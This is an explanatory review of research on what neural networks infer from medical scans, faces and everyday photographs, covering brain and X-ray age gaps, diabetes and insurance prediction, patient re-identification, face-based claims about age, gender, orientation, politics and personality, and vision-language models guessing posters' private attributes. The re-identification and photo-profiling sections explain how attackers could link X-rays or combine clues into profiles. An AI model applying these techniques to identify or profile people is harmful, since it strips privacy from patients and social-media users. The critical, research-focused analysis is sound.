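s = (spread of ages)² / [(spread of ages)² + (spread of noise)²]

If the standard deviation is 12 years for age and 7 years for the noise, *s* is about 0.75. With an average age of 50, the typical prediction is then 0.75 × age + 12.5, which gives 65 for a 70-year-old and 35 for a 30-year-old. More noise makes *s* smaller. A network that learned nothing would predict 50 for everyone, so every 70-year-old's brain would appear 20 years too young.

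Researchers usually correct this by fitting a straight line to the predictions for people whose ages they know:

predicted age = a × age + b

They then use the line in one of two ways. *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks* stretches the predictions back out by calculating the corrected age as (predicted age − b)/a. *Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks* instead subtracts the gap that is typical at each calendar age. The table applies both corrections to three hypothetical people, with a = 0.75 and b = 12.5.

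| Calendar age | Predicted age | Uncorrected gap | Gap after subtracting | Gap after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | +3 | −2 | −2.7 |
| 50 | 52 | +2 | +2 | +2.7 |
| 70 | 68 | −2 | +3 | +4 |

The uncorrected gaps are misleading for both the youngest and the oldest person. The 70-year-old's predicted age of 68 makes their brain seem young, but most 70-year-olds get a prediction of 65, so 68 is high.

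Each method has a drawback. Stretching divides every gap by *a*, which also magnifies the noise, more so for weaker networks. Researchers developed the subtraction method after stretching made the predictions from their PET scans more scattered and less accurate.

Subtracting the typical gap uses the person's real age, so it can make a bad network look good. For the network that predicts 50 for everybody, the typical gap at age 70 is −20, and subtracting it leaves a corrected gap of zero. The same happens at every other age, so the corrected predictions are perfect although the network has learned nothing. Researchers should therefore report accuracy before correction, as the study of psychotic experiences did.

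It is also safer to fit the line on people the network was not trained on, as *Accurate brain age prediction* did with a separate group. A network may have partly memorised its training images, which would make its predictions for them too close to the truth and the correction too small. Even with a separate group, a line fitted on one scanner won't remove an error that comes from another.

### Does the corrected gap measure ageing?

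Mitsuyama and colleagues ran their network on 34,197 patients from two more hospitals, all with at least one known disease. After adjusting for calendar age, they found that each extra year of gap between estimated and calendar age was associated with 8% higher odds of interstitial lung disease (scarring or inflammation of the lung), 5% higher odds of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 4% higher odds of high blood pressure. A five-year gap therefore corresponds to about 47% higher odds of interstitial lung disease. They found no clear association with heart failure or asthma after also adjusting for patients' other chronic diseases.

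That could be accelerated ageing. But the lung diseases cause some of the same changes in the lungs as ageing does, so the network may just be mistaking disease for age, as with damaged retinas.

The evidence that the brain gap measures the speed of ageing is weak. Most studies scan each person once, and someone whose brain looks old at 60 may have had an unusual brain at 20. *Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors* (Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the gap with how people's brains changed over time, and found it more closely related to early-life influences than to those changes. *Contributions of lifestyle, education, and cardiovascular risk factors* gives birth weight and genes as examples of such influences. In *Cross‐Sectional Brain Age Assessments Are Limited in Predicting Future Brain Change*, a single measurement of the gap explained less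 than 1% of the variation in the main measures of later brain change.

An age gap can still predict illness or death, since a person can be frail for reasons that date from childhood. But measuring how fast someone is ageing requires at least two scans of that person, taken years apart. Some researchers have started to do this with chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *AI aging estimates based on chest x-rays linked to mortality* describes a study that used the rate of change in X-ray age to predict deaths.

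### Finding diabetes on a chest X-ray

Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes with a blood test, not a chest X-ray. In *Opportunistic detection of type 2 diabetes using deep learning*, Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues (2023) used 271,065 chest X-rays from clinics in the Chicago suburbs to train a network to detect the disease. They compared the network with a simple formula based on age, sex, body mass index, race, language and the poverty of the patient's neighbourhood.

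Lagari, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays*, later tested the same network at a hospital in the city of Chicago. Over half the patients there were Black, compared with about 6% in the original data, and they came from much poorer neighbourhoods. The table gives the AUCs. (The city team's formula left out language.)

| Test | Patients | Formula | X-ray | Both |
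|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago suburbs, 2022 | 9,943 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 5,026 | – | 0.77 | – |
| City of Chicago | 39,908 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| City of Chicago, diabetes within three years | 19,671 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The result holds on outside data, with somewhat lower performance, although three of the original researchers also worked on the Chicago test. The X-ray contains information about diabetes that body weight alone doesn't explain, since body mass index on its own scored only 0.61 in the city. But most of the network's performance can be matched using a few easily collected facts about the patient, and the X-ray added almost nothing for people who did not yet have diabetes.

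The network seems to use features that a radiologist can see. Pyrros and colleagues covered parts of the images and, separately, used software to exaggerate the features that raised the network's score. Both methods highlighted fat in the centre of the chest, in the upper abdomen and above the collarbones, and the software also highlighted the brightness of the ribs and collarbones. Radiologists don't normally report these features because they are looking for something else. Where a person carries fat matters for diabetes, which may be why the network did well even among people of normal weight, with an AUC of 0.89 (though only 79 of them had diabetes).

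Such a network is meant to find people who don't know they are ill, but nearly all the patients counted as diabetic already had a diagnosis, so these scores mostly measure how well it detects known cases. In the 2022 test, the network flagged 1,381 people who had neither a diagnosis nor a result from the usual blood test, and nobody has reported how many of them had diabetes. The network detected 85% of known cases and wrongly flagged 32% of everyone else. About 1–2% of American adults have undiagnosed diabetes, according to Lagari and colleagues. If the network works equally well on them, only one flag in 20 to 40 would be correct. Using it might still be worthwhile, since a cheap blood test would show which of the people flagged have diabetes.

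There is more direct evidence that scans can reveal thin bones. The review *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* describes a trial of a tool called Rho on 987 patients who had X-rays for other reasons. Rho flagged 655 of them as having low bone density, which included mildly low density, and 74% of its flags were correct when checked against the standard bone-density scan. When radiologists mentioned the flag in their report, 12% of patients received a new diagnosis of osteoporosis, compared with 5% when they didn't.

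### Health insurance

In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether Americans had private or public health insurance, which is not a fact about the body. They counted Medicaid, for people on low incomes, and Medicare, mainly for people over 65, as public. The best network scored 0.70 on the Boston X-rays and 0.68 on the Stanford ones. With shuffled labels it scored 0.50. Chen and colleagues reported the same scores in the version they published in July 2026.

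An AUC of 0.70 is weak, about the same as for predicting smoking from the retina. The team trained and tested a separate network for each hospital. The finding appeared at both, but no network has yet predicted insurance at a hospital it was not trained on.

Age is an obvious possible explanation for why models can predict a patient's insurance type from a chest X-ray. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* had already reported a score of 0.70 for insurance, and its heat maps highlighted bones and joints, as they did for age. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, people aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of Medicare patients but 32% of the X-rays of privately insured patients. Chen's team therefore excluded everyone aged 65 or over, along with every X-ray that showed a disease or a medical device.

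They then tried to predict insurance from age, sex and race without the image, and got an AUC of at most 0.59. By the bell-curve arithmetic, even a network that detected all three perfectly would need another source of information, with an AUC of about 0.68 by itself, to reach 0.70. A network trained only on White patients in Boston scored 0.695, almost the same as before. So race isn't the explanation, and age probably isn't either, although the team sorted ages into three broad bands, which may hide some of age's effect.

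Differences between hospitals can't explain the Boston result, because all those X-rays come from one hospital. Chen and colleagues also argue that the signal probably comes from patients' bodies, since the score was highest at this single site. That argument is weak, because they had nearly six times as many images from Boston as from Stanford, and they attribute the lower scores to the smaller dataset.

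Differences within the hospital are still possible. The team mixed X-rays taken standing with X-rays taken in bed, and patients with different insurance may arrive by different routes. The view alone is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.70, because the share of bedside X-rays would have to differ by 40 percentage points between the two groups. But it could contribute, along with differences in the machine or ward.

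Health seems at least as likely an explanation. Americans under 65 qualify for Medicare mainly through disability or kidney failure, so the publicly insured group includes people who qualified because they were ill. An X-ray with no listed disease can still show how heavy and muscular somebody is, and the team did not test the effect of body weight. They also did not check whether the same network could predict something irrelevant, such as whether patients ate beans, as in the knee study. Without these tests, it is too early to say that poverty itself changes how the chest looks on an X-ray.

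### Can a network recognise the person?

Hospitals that share X-rays for research remove the names and cover any writing on the image. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues tested whether this makes the images anonymous, using a public US National Institutes of Health archive of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 people.

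Their system runs two X-rays through identical copies of a network, which turn each image into a list of 128 numbers. It then compares the lists and scores how likely the images are to show the same person. The team trained it on 800,000 pairs, half of which showed the same patient twice. On new patients, it recognised 93% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 1.8% of the others. A second network ranked all the images in an archive by their similarity to a given X-ray. The team tested both networks on two outside archives without retraining them.

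| Archive | AUC for matching pairs | Closest image is the same person |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (new patients) | 0.994 | 99.6% |
| Stanford | 0.987 | 94.4% |
| COVID-19 collection | 0.976 | 88.2% |

The result held on outside data. Heat maps highlighted the ribs, the collarbones and the outline of the lungs, which change slowly. A version of the system recognised 86% of matching pairs taken twelve years apart, compared with 97% of those taken within a year. New diseases made almost no difference to recognition.

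Some of the system's success may come from features of the image files rather than of the patients' bodies. Two X-rays of one patient often come from the same hospital, which may process them in the same way, and some images in the COVID-19 collection have visible markers or dates. Packhäuser and colleagues acknowledge this, but it is unlikely to explain the result in the main archive, where the system also had to tell apart patients whose images had been prepared in the same way.

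A high score for matching pairs of X-rays doesn't make it easy to find one person in an archive. At a false-match rate of 1.8%, comparing one X-ray with the whole archive would produce about 2,000 wrong matches alongside the three or four right ones. Ranking the images by similarity solves this problem if the person is in the archive. If they aren't, the closest image always belongs to a stranger, and the percentages in the table don't measure how often an attacker would notice the mistake.

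An attacker also needs another X-ray of somebody they can already name, perhaps from a stolen disc or a hacked hospital, because an X-ray alone doesn't reveal a name. They can then find that person in the public archive and read whatever it records, such as diagnoses. Unlike the other results in this section, matching X-rays gives the attacker recorded facts rather than guesses. It also differs from membership inference, which tests whether a model learned from a particular person's data. Even without a name, an attacker could link one patient's records across several archives and learn more about that patient.

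So a chest X-ray shared without a name is not strictly anonymous, because someone who has a named X-ray of the same patient could match the two. Other kinds of scan may have the same problem, since *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray* (2025) extends the approach to MRI. Researchers could also use such a system to check whether the same patient appears in both their training data and their supposedly independent test data, which they otherwise can't tell when neither archive includes names.

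## What can be inferred from a face, and how sound are the claims?

Anyone can guess a stranger's age or sex from a face, so neither is a hidden attribute. Researchers have also tried to predict illness, sexual orientation, political views and personality from photographs of faces, and the evidence for these varies a great deal. People can choose how their faces look in photographs, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with retinas and X-rays. They put on make-up or grow a beard, choose a flattering angle, and upload the picture they like best. A network can learn from all of these choices, and its score doesn't show whether it used them or the face itself.

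### How accurately can software estimate age?

The best evidence on age estimation comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' software on about 11 million government photographs that the companies have never had access to. NIST reports that the lowest average error on a set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

By August 2025, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), an ongoing report, covered 33 algorithms. For people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years, depending on the algorithm and the type of photograph. One of the best algorithms, from Regula Forensics, had an average error of 2.0 to 2.6 years across all four types of photograph. As in the chest CT study, the narrow age range makes these errors hard to judge. If the ages were evenly spread,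 always answering "21 and a half" would be wrong by only 1.75 years on average, although choosing that answer requires knowing that everyone is between 18 and 24. The average error also doesn't show how many children the software mistakes for adults.

Age estimates are noisy even for one person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, in nearly the same pose. NIST ran age-estimation algorithms on 1,991 of these pictures, and the average error ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years across algorithms. From one day to the next, the estimates moved by one to three years on average. Putting on glasses or smiling can also shift an estimate.

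Some of the error is consistent for a given person, because some people look old or young for their age. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports that the error of one of the algorithms tested, from the company Idemia, fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years when it also received an earlier photograph of the same person and the person's age at the time.

### Is that good enough for age checks?

Websites use these estimates to keep children away from adult content. Because the estimates are imprecise, a site usually sets a "challenge age" above the legal limit. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives 25 as the standard challenge age where the limit is 18. Anyone the software estimates to be under 25 has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document or credit card.

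The table shows results for Regula's algorithm on good-quality photographs from immigration offices. NIST weighted each year of age from 18 to 71 equally when calculating the share of adults sent to a second check.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds let through | Adults sent to a second check | Adults who really are below the challenge age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | under 10% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
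| 28 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so nearly all the inconvenience to adults comes from the policy. Even a perfect algorithm would stop everyone aged 18 to 24. More accurate software would help mainly by letting sites lower the challenge age.

Results differ greatly between groups, which overall figures don't show. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and the next table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom three of the better algorithms estimated to be 25 or older.

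| 17-year-olds born in | Regula | Idemia | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa, girls | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| East Asia, girls | 1.3% | 1.3% | 12% |
| Eastern Europe, girls | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| East Africa, boys | 0.3% | 0% | 1.2% |
| East Asia, boys | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe, boys | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Some of these figures have a margin of error of two or three percentage points, but the difference between girls and boys is clear, and it means the checks protect girls less well. A few weaker algorithms do worse on boys. NIST says the reasons for the higher error on female faces are unknown. Make-up is an obvious possible cause, but NIST's test doesn't measure its effect.

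The gaps between demographic groups are narrowing among the newest age-estimation algorithms, according to Biometric Update's report on May 2026 results, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. There is still no single best algorithm, because the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the people in the photographs, the image resolution and the threshold, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

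Age checks for social media are much harder because they must separate children from slightly older children. In August 2025 the best average error for ages 13 to 16 was about two years, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a site that admits everyone who is estimated to be 16 or older would let in about a fifth of children who have just turned 14 and reject about a third of those who have just turned 17. Setting the threshold well above 16 would fix the first problem but reject many more 17-year-olds.

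In practice, a site might not check a user's age at all. Australia bans under-16s from social media, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that when testers there opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16, nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

### Gender classifiers and the people they get wrong

Software that labels faces as male or female became controversial in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, sorted them by skin tone, and ran them through three commercial services. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table shows the error rates.

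| Service | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The second audit also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%. The companies tested in *Gender Shades* could evidently fix much of the problem within about a year. These figures describe products from 2017 and 2018 and are now out of date. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender and age labels from its face service.

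Skin tone itself may not have caused the errors. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM digitally lightened and darkened faces and found that this hardly changed the classifications. They also cropped out the hair and found that it didn't explain the gap either. Classifiers treated lip and eye make-up as strong evidence that a face was female, so a woman without make-up was more likely to be misclassified.

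In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research papers on automatic gender recognition and found that about 95% treated gender as binary. A classifier that can only output "male" or "female" will be wrong about every non-binary person, whatever its training data. It will also misclassify some transgender people, because it relies only on appearance.

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial gender classifiers on 2,450 Instagram photographs whose owners had tagged them with their own gender. On average, the classifiers correctly labelled 98% of the women and men who had not tagged themselves as transgender, but only 87% of trans women and 71% of trans men. They were wrong about everyone who identified as agender, genderqueer or non-binary. A classifier can make these errors and still score high overall, because these groups are a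 small share of most test sets. Its predictions are closer to how a stranger would label somebody than to the person's gender.

### Recognising genetic conditions

Some genetic conditions change the shape of the face, and specialists already use these changes to help diagnose them. In *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, Gurovich and colleagues (2019) trained a system called DeepGestalt on more than 17,000 photographs of patients with over 200 conditions. The system analyses several regions of the face separately, combines the results, and ranks the conditions by how well they match the face.

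DeepGestalt included the correct condition in its top ten suggestions for 91% of 502 new photographs. A random list of ten would include it about 5% of the time. In a smaller test on Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which causes arched eyebrows that often meet in the middle, DeepGestalt classified 31 of 32 photographs correctly, while 65 experts in an earlier study had averaged 75%.

This is strong evidence that the face contains the information. The cause is known, and doctors can confirm the answer with a genetic test. But all 502 patients had a condition that the system had learned, so the 91% doesn't measure how often it would suggest a disorder for a healthy child. The system is more useful for deciding which genes to test when a doctor already suspects a genetic condition.

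Its accuracy also depends on the faces it was trained on. Lumaka and colleagues (2017) tested the same company's software on children with Down syndrome, and it recognised the condition in 80% of Belgian children but only 37% of Congolese children. The rate for Congolese children rose sharply once the training data included more African faces, so the gap came from a shortage of those faces.

### Does looking old mean poor health?

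*FaceAge* (Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of the retinal age gap to faces. The researchers trained a network to estimate age from photographs of 58,851 people whom they presumed to be healthy, nearly all from a public collection of celebrity pictures. They then ran it on 6,196 cancer patients in the Netherlands and the United States. On average, the network estimated the patients to be 4.8 years older than they were.

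That figure is hard to interpret because film stars have make-up artists and good lighting, so anyone photographed in a hospital might look old by comparison. The team also found that the cancer patients looked older for their age than a group of people without cancer, which is a better comparison as long as the photographs of both groups were equally flattering.

The link with survival is more convincing, because it compares patients with one another. Among the 4,906 Dutch patients, those who looked ten years older died at 1.15 times the rate, after adjustment for actual age, sex and type of cancer. Two American groups, of 573 and 717 patients, had similar ratios. The effect is modest, since the average gap of 4.8 years corresponds to a death rate about 7% higher.

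The team also asked ten clinicians and researchers to predict which of 100 patients receiving palliative radiotherapy would survive the next few months. The participants scored an AUC of 0.74 using each patient's photograph and clinical details, and 0.80 with help from FaceAge. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the work, announced that FaceAge had outperformed clinicians. The participants' improvement with FaceAge is more relevant to patients, since no hospital would use the software without a doctor, and it is a useful gain, though the test was small.

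Two follow-up studies appeared in 2026. Lee, Haugg and colleagues, in *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification*, applied the network to a much larger group of cancer patients. Haugg and colleagues, in *Face aging rate quantifies change in biological age to predict cancer outcomes*, compared photographs taken at different times from nearly 2,300 patients and calculated how fast each face had aged:

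face ageing rate = (later FaceAge − earlier FaceAge) / years between the photographs

Harvard's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) reports that patients who looked younger than their age lived longer, as did those whose faces aged more slowly during treatment.

Raymond Mak, one of the researchers, said in Mass General Brigham's announcement that the rate allows "near real-time tracking of an individual's health". There is reason to doubt this, because over short intervals a small error in estimated age produces a large error in the rate. Age estimates for Kalina moved by at least a year from one day to the next. If FaceAge is similarly noisy, a one-year error between photographs taken three months apart would add four years of apparent aging per year to a patient's rate. Such errors average out over thousands of patients but can still distort the rate for one person.

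The study of ageing rates used existing records, and most of the patients were white, according to epocrates. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a study of lung cancer patients, says that its face-age model is mainly suited to people over 60 and that it did not account for sun exposure or cosmetic procedures. The network will therefore rate someone as healthier after a facelift even if their health has not changed.

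### Can a network tell who is gay?

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski at Stanford made a notorious claim about faces in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018). They took 35,326 photographs of White Americans from a dating website and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partners that person was looking for. They used an existing face-recognition network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then trained a simple classifier to predict orientation from those numbers.

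| Judge | Gay or straight men | Gay or straight women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Classifier, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| People, one photograph | 61% | 54% |

These figures are the shares of pairs, each with one gay and one straight person, in which the judge correctly identified the gay person. Picking gay men out of a crowd is much harder because few men are gay. In the paper's example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men the classifier rated most likely to be gay actually were, even with five photographs of each man.

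Wang and Kosinski argued that the results fit a theory in which hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. They chose a face-recognition network because such networks learn to ignore lighting and expression. They reported that even the outline of the face was informative about orientation.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell responded to the claim that algorithms can detect sexual orientation from faces in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They asked 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. Straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear eyeshadow, and gay men were more likely than straight men to wear glasses. Straight men also tended to take selfies from lower down, which makes the chin look bigger, so the outline of a face in a photo depends partly on how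 the person holds the phone.

They then tested how well such differences could distinguish a lesbian from a straight woman, given one of each. Guessing that the woman who wears eyeshadow is straight, and flipping a coin if both or neither do, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, on matters such as make-up and hair length, raised the figure to 70%. The network had scored 71% for women from one photograph. This shows that a score of 71% requires no difference in anatomy, though it doesn't prove that the network used make-up.

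John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019), a master's thesis, repeated the experiment with 20,910 new photographs from dating websites. The network scored 68% for men and 77% for women, which reproduced the basic finding, although this time women were easier to classify. Leuner also found that camera angle wasn't correlated with orientation in these photographs, and that changing somebody's make-up, glasses or beard did not change the predictions much. Both results count against the simplest version of the critics' account.

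But Leuner also blurred the photographs until little was left except patches of colour and brightness, and a model trained on the blurred images still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. These images show hardly any bone structure but preserve skin tone, lighting and some of the background, all of which vary with lifestyle and with how people take pictures.

Kosinski's main reply to critics was that the cause doesn't matter for privacy. If software can predict orientation from photographs that people post, it threatens gay people whether it uses their jaws or their glasses. He is right about that, because dating photographs do carry information about orientation, and software can use it better than untrained people can. But the claim that orientation shows in the anatomy of the face remains unproven. To test it, researchers would have to photograph everyone in the same way.

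### Political views, with and without the beard

Kosinski has since run that kind of test for politics. He first did another large study of photographs that people had chosen themselves, *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), which covered more than a million users of Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Britain and Canada. Given a liberal and a conservative, the classifier correctly identified which was which 72% of the time, compared with 55% for people and 66% for a 100-question personality test.

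Some of that accuracy came from demographics, since older people, men and White people in these countries are more likely to be conservative. When both people in a pair had the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell only to 69%. Kosinski also tested obvious cues such as head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair. Together they gave 59% accuracy, which leaves most of the signal unexplained.

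For *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory. The participants wore black T-shirts, tied back their hair, took off their jewellery and make-up, and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. With age, gender and ethnicity held constant, the correlation with participants' political scores was 0.22 for the algorithm's predictions and 0.21 for those of human judges.

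A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. If the participants are split into a more liberal and a more conservative half, and one person is drawn from each, this corresponds to correctly picking the more conservative person in about 60% of pairs, compared with 69% in the earlier study. The drop suggests that much of the earlier signal came from self-presentation, though the new algorithm also had far fewer faces to learn from. The machine's large advantage over people also disappeared.

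However, the critics' account doesn't easily explain why the model built from the laboratory photographs also worked slightly on ordinary photographs of 3,401 politicians, with a correlation of about 0.13. Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. This difference may not be inborn, because body weight and long-term habits also change the lower face. Grooming products can also have lasting effects on skin. A plain photograph therefore contains a little information about political views, but far too little to judge an individual.

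### Personality and pay

Claims about personality rest on a similarly weak signal. Kachur and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, trained networks on 31,367 selfies from 12,447 volunteers who had filled in a questionnaire. The Big Five are the traits psychologists most often measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The average correlation between the predictions and the questionnaires was 0.24. Given two random people, the networks correctly picked the one who scored higher on a trait 58% of the time. The researchers compared this result with earlier studies rather than asking people to judge the same selfies.

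In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the LinkedIn profile photographs of 96,000 business-school graduates. The resulting personality estimates, which they call the "Photo Big Five", predicted graduates' pay, seniority, later promotions and the rank of their school. The estimates were only modestly related to grades and test scores, but improved predictions of career success by about as much as grades and scores did.

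But employers see faces too, so if managers prefer people who look confident or conscientious, such people will earn more even if their looks are unrelated to their character. Attractiveness, social class and the money for a good photographer could all affect both the score and the salary. A correlation of 0.24 leaves about 94% of the variation in personality unexplained, so the score could largely reflect these other influences.

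The study therefore supports the claim that LinkedIn photographs predict careers, but not that they do so by revealing personality. An employer who used the score to choose staff might be automating the prejudices of earlier employers. To find out whether the score reflects personality or prejudice, researchers could test whether it still predicts performance in jobs where nobody sees the worker's face and output is easy to measure.

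## What can general AI models infer from everyday photographs and videos?

The networks described so far each learned one task from images labelled with the answer. Vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are general AI models that take images and text and answer in text. They can guess a person's age or income without being trained specifically for that task. When a user uploads a photograph and asks, the model combines what the picture shows with general knowledge, such as which brands people buy in which countries.

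Most of the clues are visible to people, unlike signs of race in an X-ray. Anyone can see a football pennant on a bedroom wall, and a patient person with a search engine can find out where the team plays. Models now make this work take far less human effort. Few people would spend an hour studying a stranger's kitchen, but a program can examine thousands overnight.

### Photographs with nobody in them

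Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*. They took photographs that people had posted under pseudonyms on Reddit and labelled each one with whatever they could work out about the poster from the picture, using web searches where necessary. They then dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, fewer than 10% of them from pictures that showed any part of a person.

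The team tested seven models. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Pro and the best of the freely downloadable models, CogAgent-VQA.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Where the person lives | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Where the picture was taken | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
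| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Has a partner or not | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |

Overall, GPT-4V was right 77.6% of the time. It did best on sex, although at least three-quarters of the sex labels came from pictures that showed no part of a person. All three models did badly on income. The 69% accuracy for partners could be luck, since it represents only 18 correct answers out of 26, and random guessing would average 13. Gemini Pro scored low on sex mostly because it often answered, reasonably, that nobody's sex could be inferred from a picture without a person.

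The location figures overstate accuracy because an answer counted as correct if it named the right country, even when the label named a state or city. When the answer had to be as precise as the label, GPT-4V's accuracy in inferring where people live fell from 87% to 58%.

The labels are a bigger problem, because they are the researchers' own guesses, kept unless the poster's comments contradicted them. The researchers also labelled only what they thought they could infer reliably, so the test leaves out photographs from which they could infer nothing. The 94.5% is therefore how often GPT-4V agreed with careful human guesses about photographs the researchers found readable. If the researchers and the model both assume that a pink bedroom belongs to a woman, and the poster's comments don't say otherwise, the model's answer counts as correct even if it is wrong.

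The cost comparison is more robust. Labelling took the researchers about 40 hours, worth roughly $1,400, while GPT-4V answered every question in five minutes for $12. That is about $2.50 an answer for the researchers and two cents for the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers also had to decide which attributes each photograph revealed, while the model received only questions that had an answer. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, inferring these attributes would be too cheap for the price to protect anybody.

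All seven models are now old. They ranked in nearly the same order on this task as on a general test of visual understanding, so today's much stronger models can probably do it better.

### From a kitchen to a profile

Tömekçe and colleagues gave GPT-4V a photograph of a kitchen and asked where its owner lives. The model based its first answer on the appliances, which looked American. A document in the picture was too small to read, so the model gave the coordinates of that area, and the researchers' software cropped it, enlarged it and sent it back. The enlarged image showed a Colorado state tax filing. Across the dataset, this automatic zooming raised the model's accuracy in precisely identifying where people live from 58% to 65%.

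Colorado has about 6 million people. Suppose that other things in the kitchen suggest a woman in her thirties, which leaves fewer than half a million, and that a nurse's uniform hangs on the door, which leaves some tens of thousands at most. Each clue is weak, but each removes most of the remaining candidates. (A tax form may also have a name on it, which would make the rest unnecessary.)

The errors multiply too. If mistakes about different attributes are independent, GPT-4V's chance of getting sex, age, occupation and home location all right is

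0.945 × 0.744 × 0.774 × 0.870 ≈ 0.47

So although the model usually gets each of the four attributes right, more than half of its profiles contain at least one error, even when the right country counts as a correct location.

In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) study how harmless details can combine to identify someone. In their example, a photograph shows a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these details identifies the patient on its own, but together they may leave only a few candidates, and the clinic's schedule could then reveal which one is the patient. They also cite the classic finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans.

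That figure is so high because an average American postcode has roughly 10,000 residents, while 80 years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations, so most residents have a combination to themselves. But this depends on knowing the exact date of birth. A model that correctly infers someone's sex and ten-year age range still leaves around 600 possible people in the postcode. Inferred attributes are therefore far less identifying than recorded ones, and visible text is usually the most dangerous thing in a photograph.

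Tsaprazlis and colleagues sorted 22 attributes into four levels of severity, from those that identify a person on their own, such as a recognisable face, to harmless background details. They scored 6,736 images by the attributes they contain. Leading models matched these scores fairly well when given the scheme, but underrated the risk that comes from combining details. The scoring has a similar weakness because, by design, one attribute from a higher level outweighs any number from the levels below. A photograph showing only a full name, even a common one, therefore scores higher than one showing a postcode, a birth date and a gender.

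### Are the models better than people?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online, along with facts about the people who made them. These facts are more trustworthy than the Reddit labels. The researchers asked several models to infer seven attributes of each video's maker, and had 60 people do the same for ten videos each. They conclude that the models are "superhuman".

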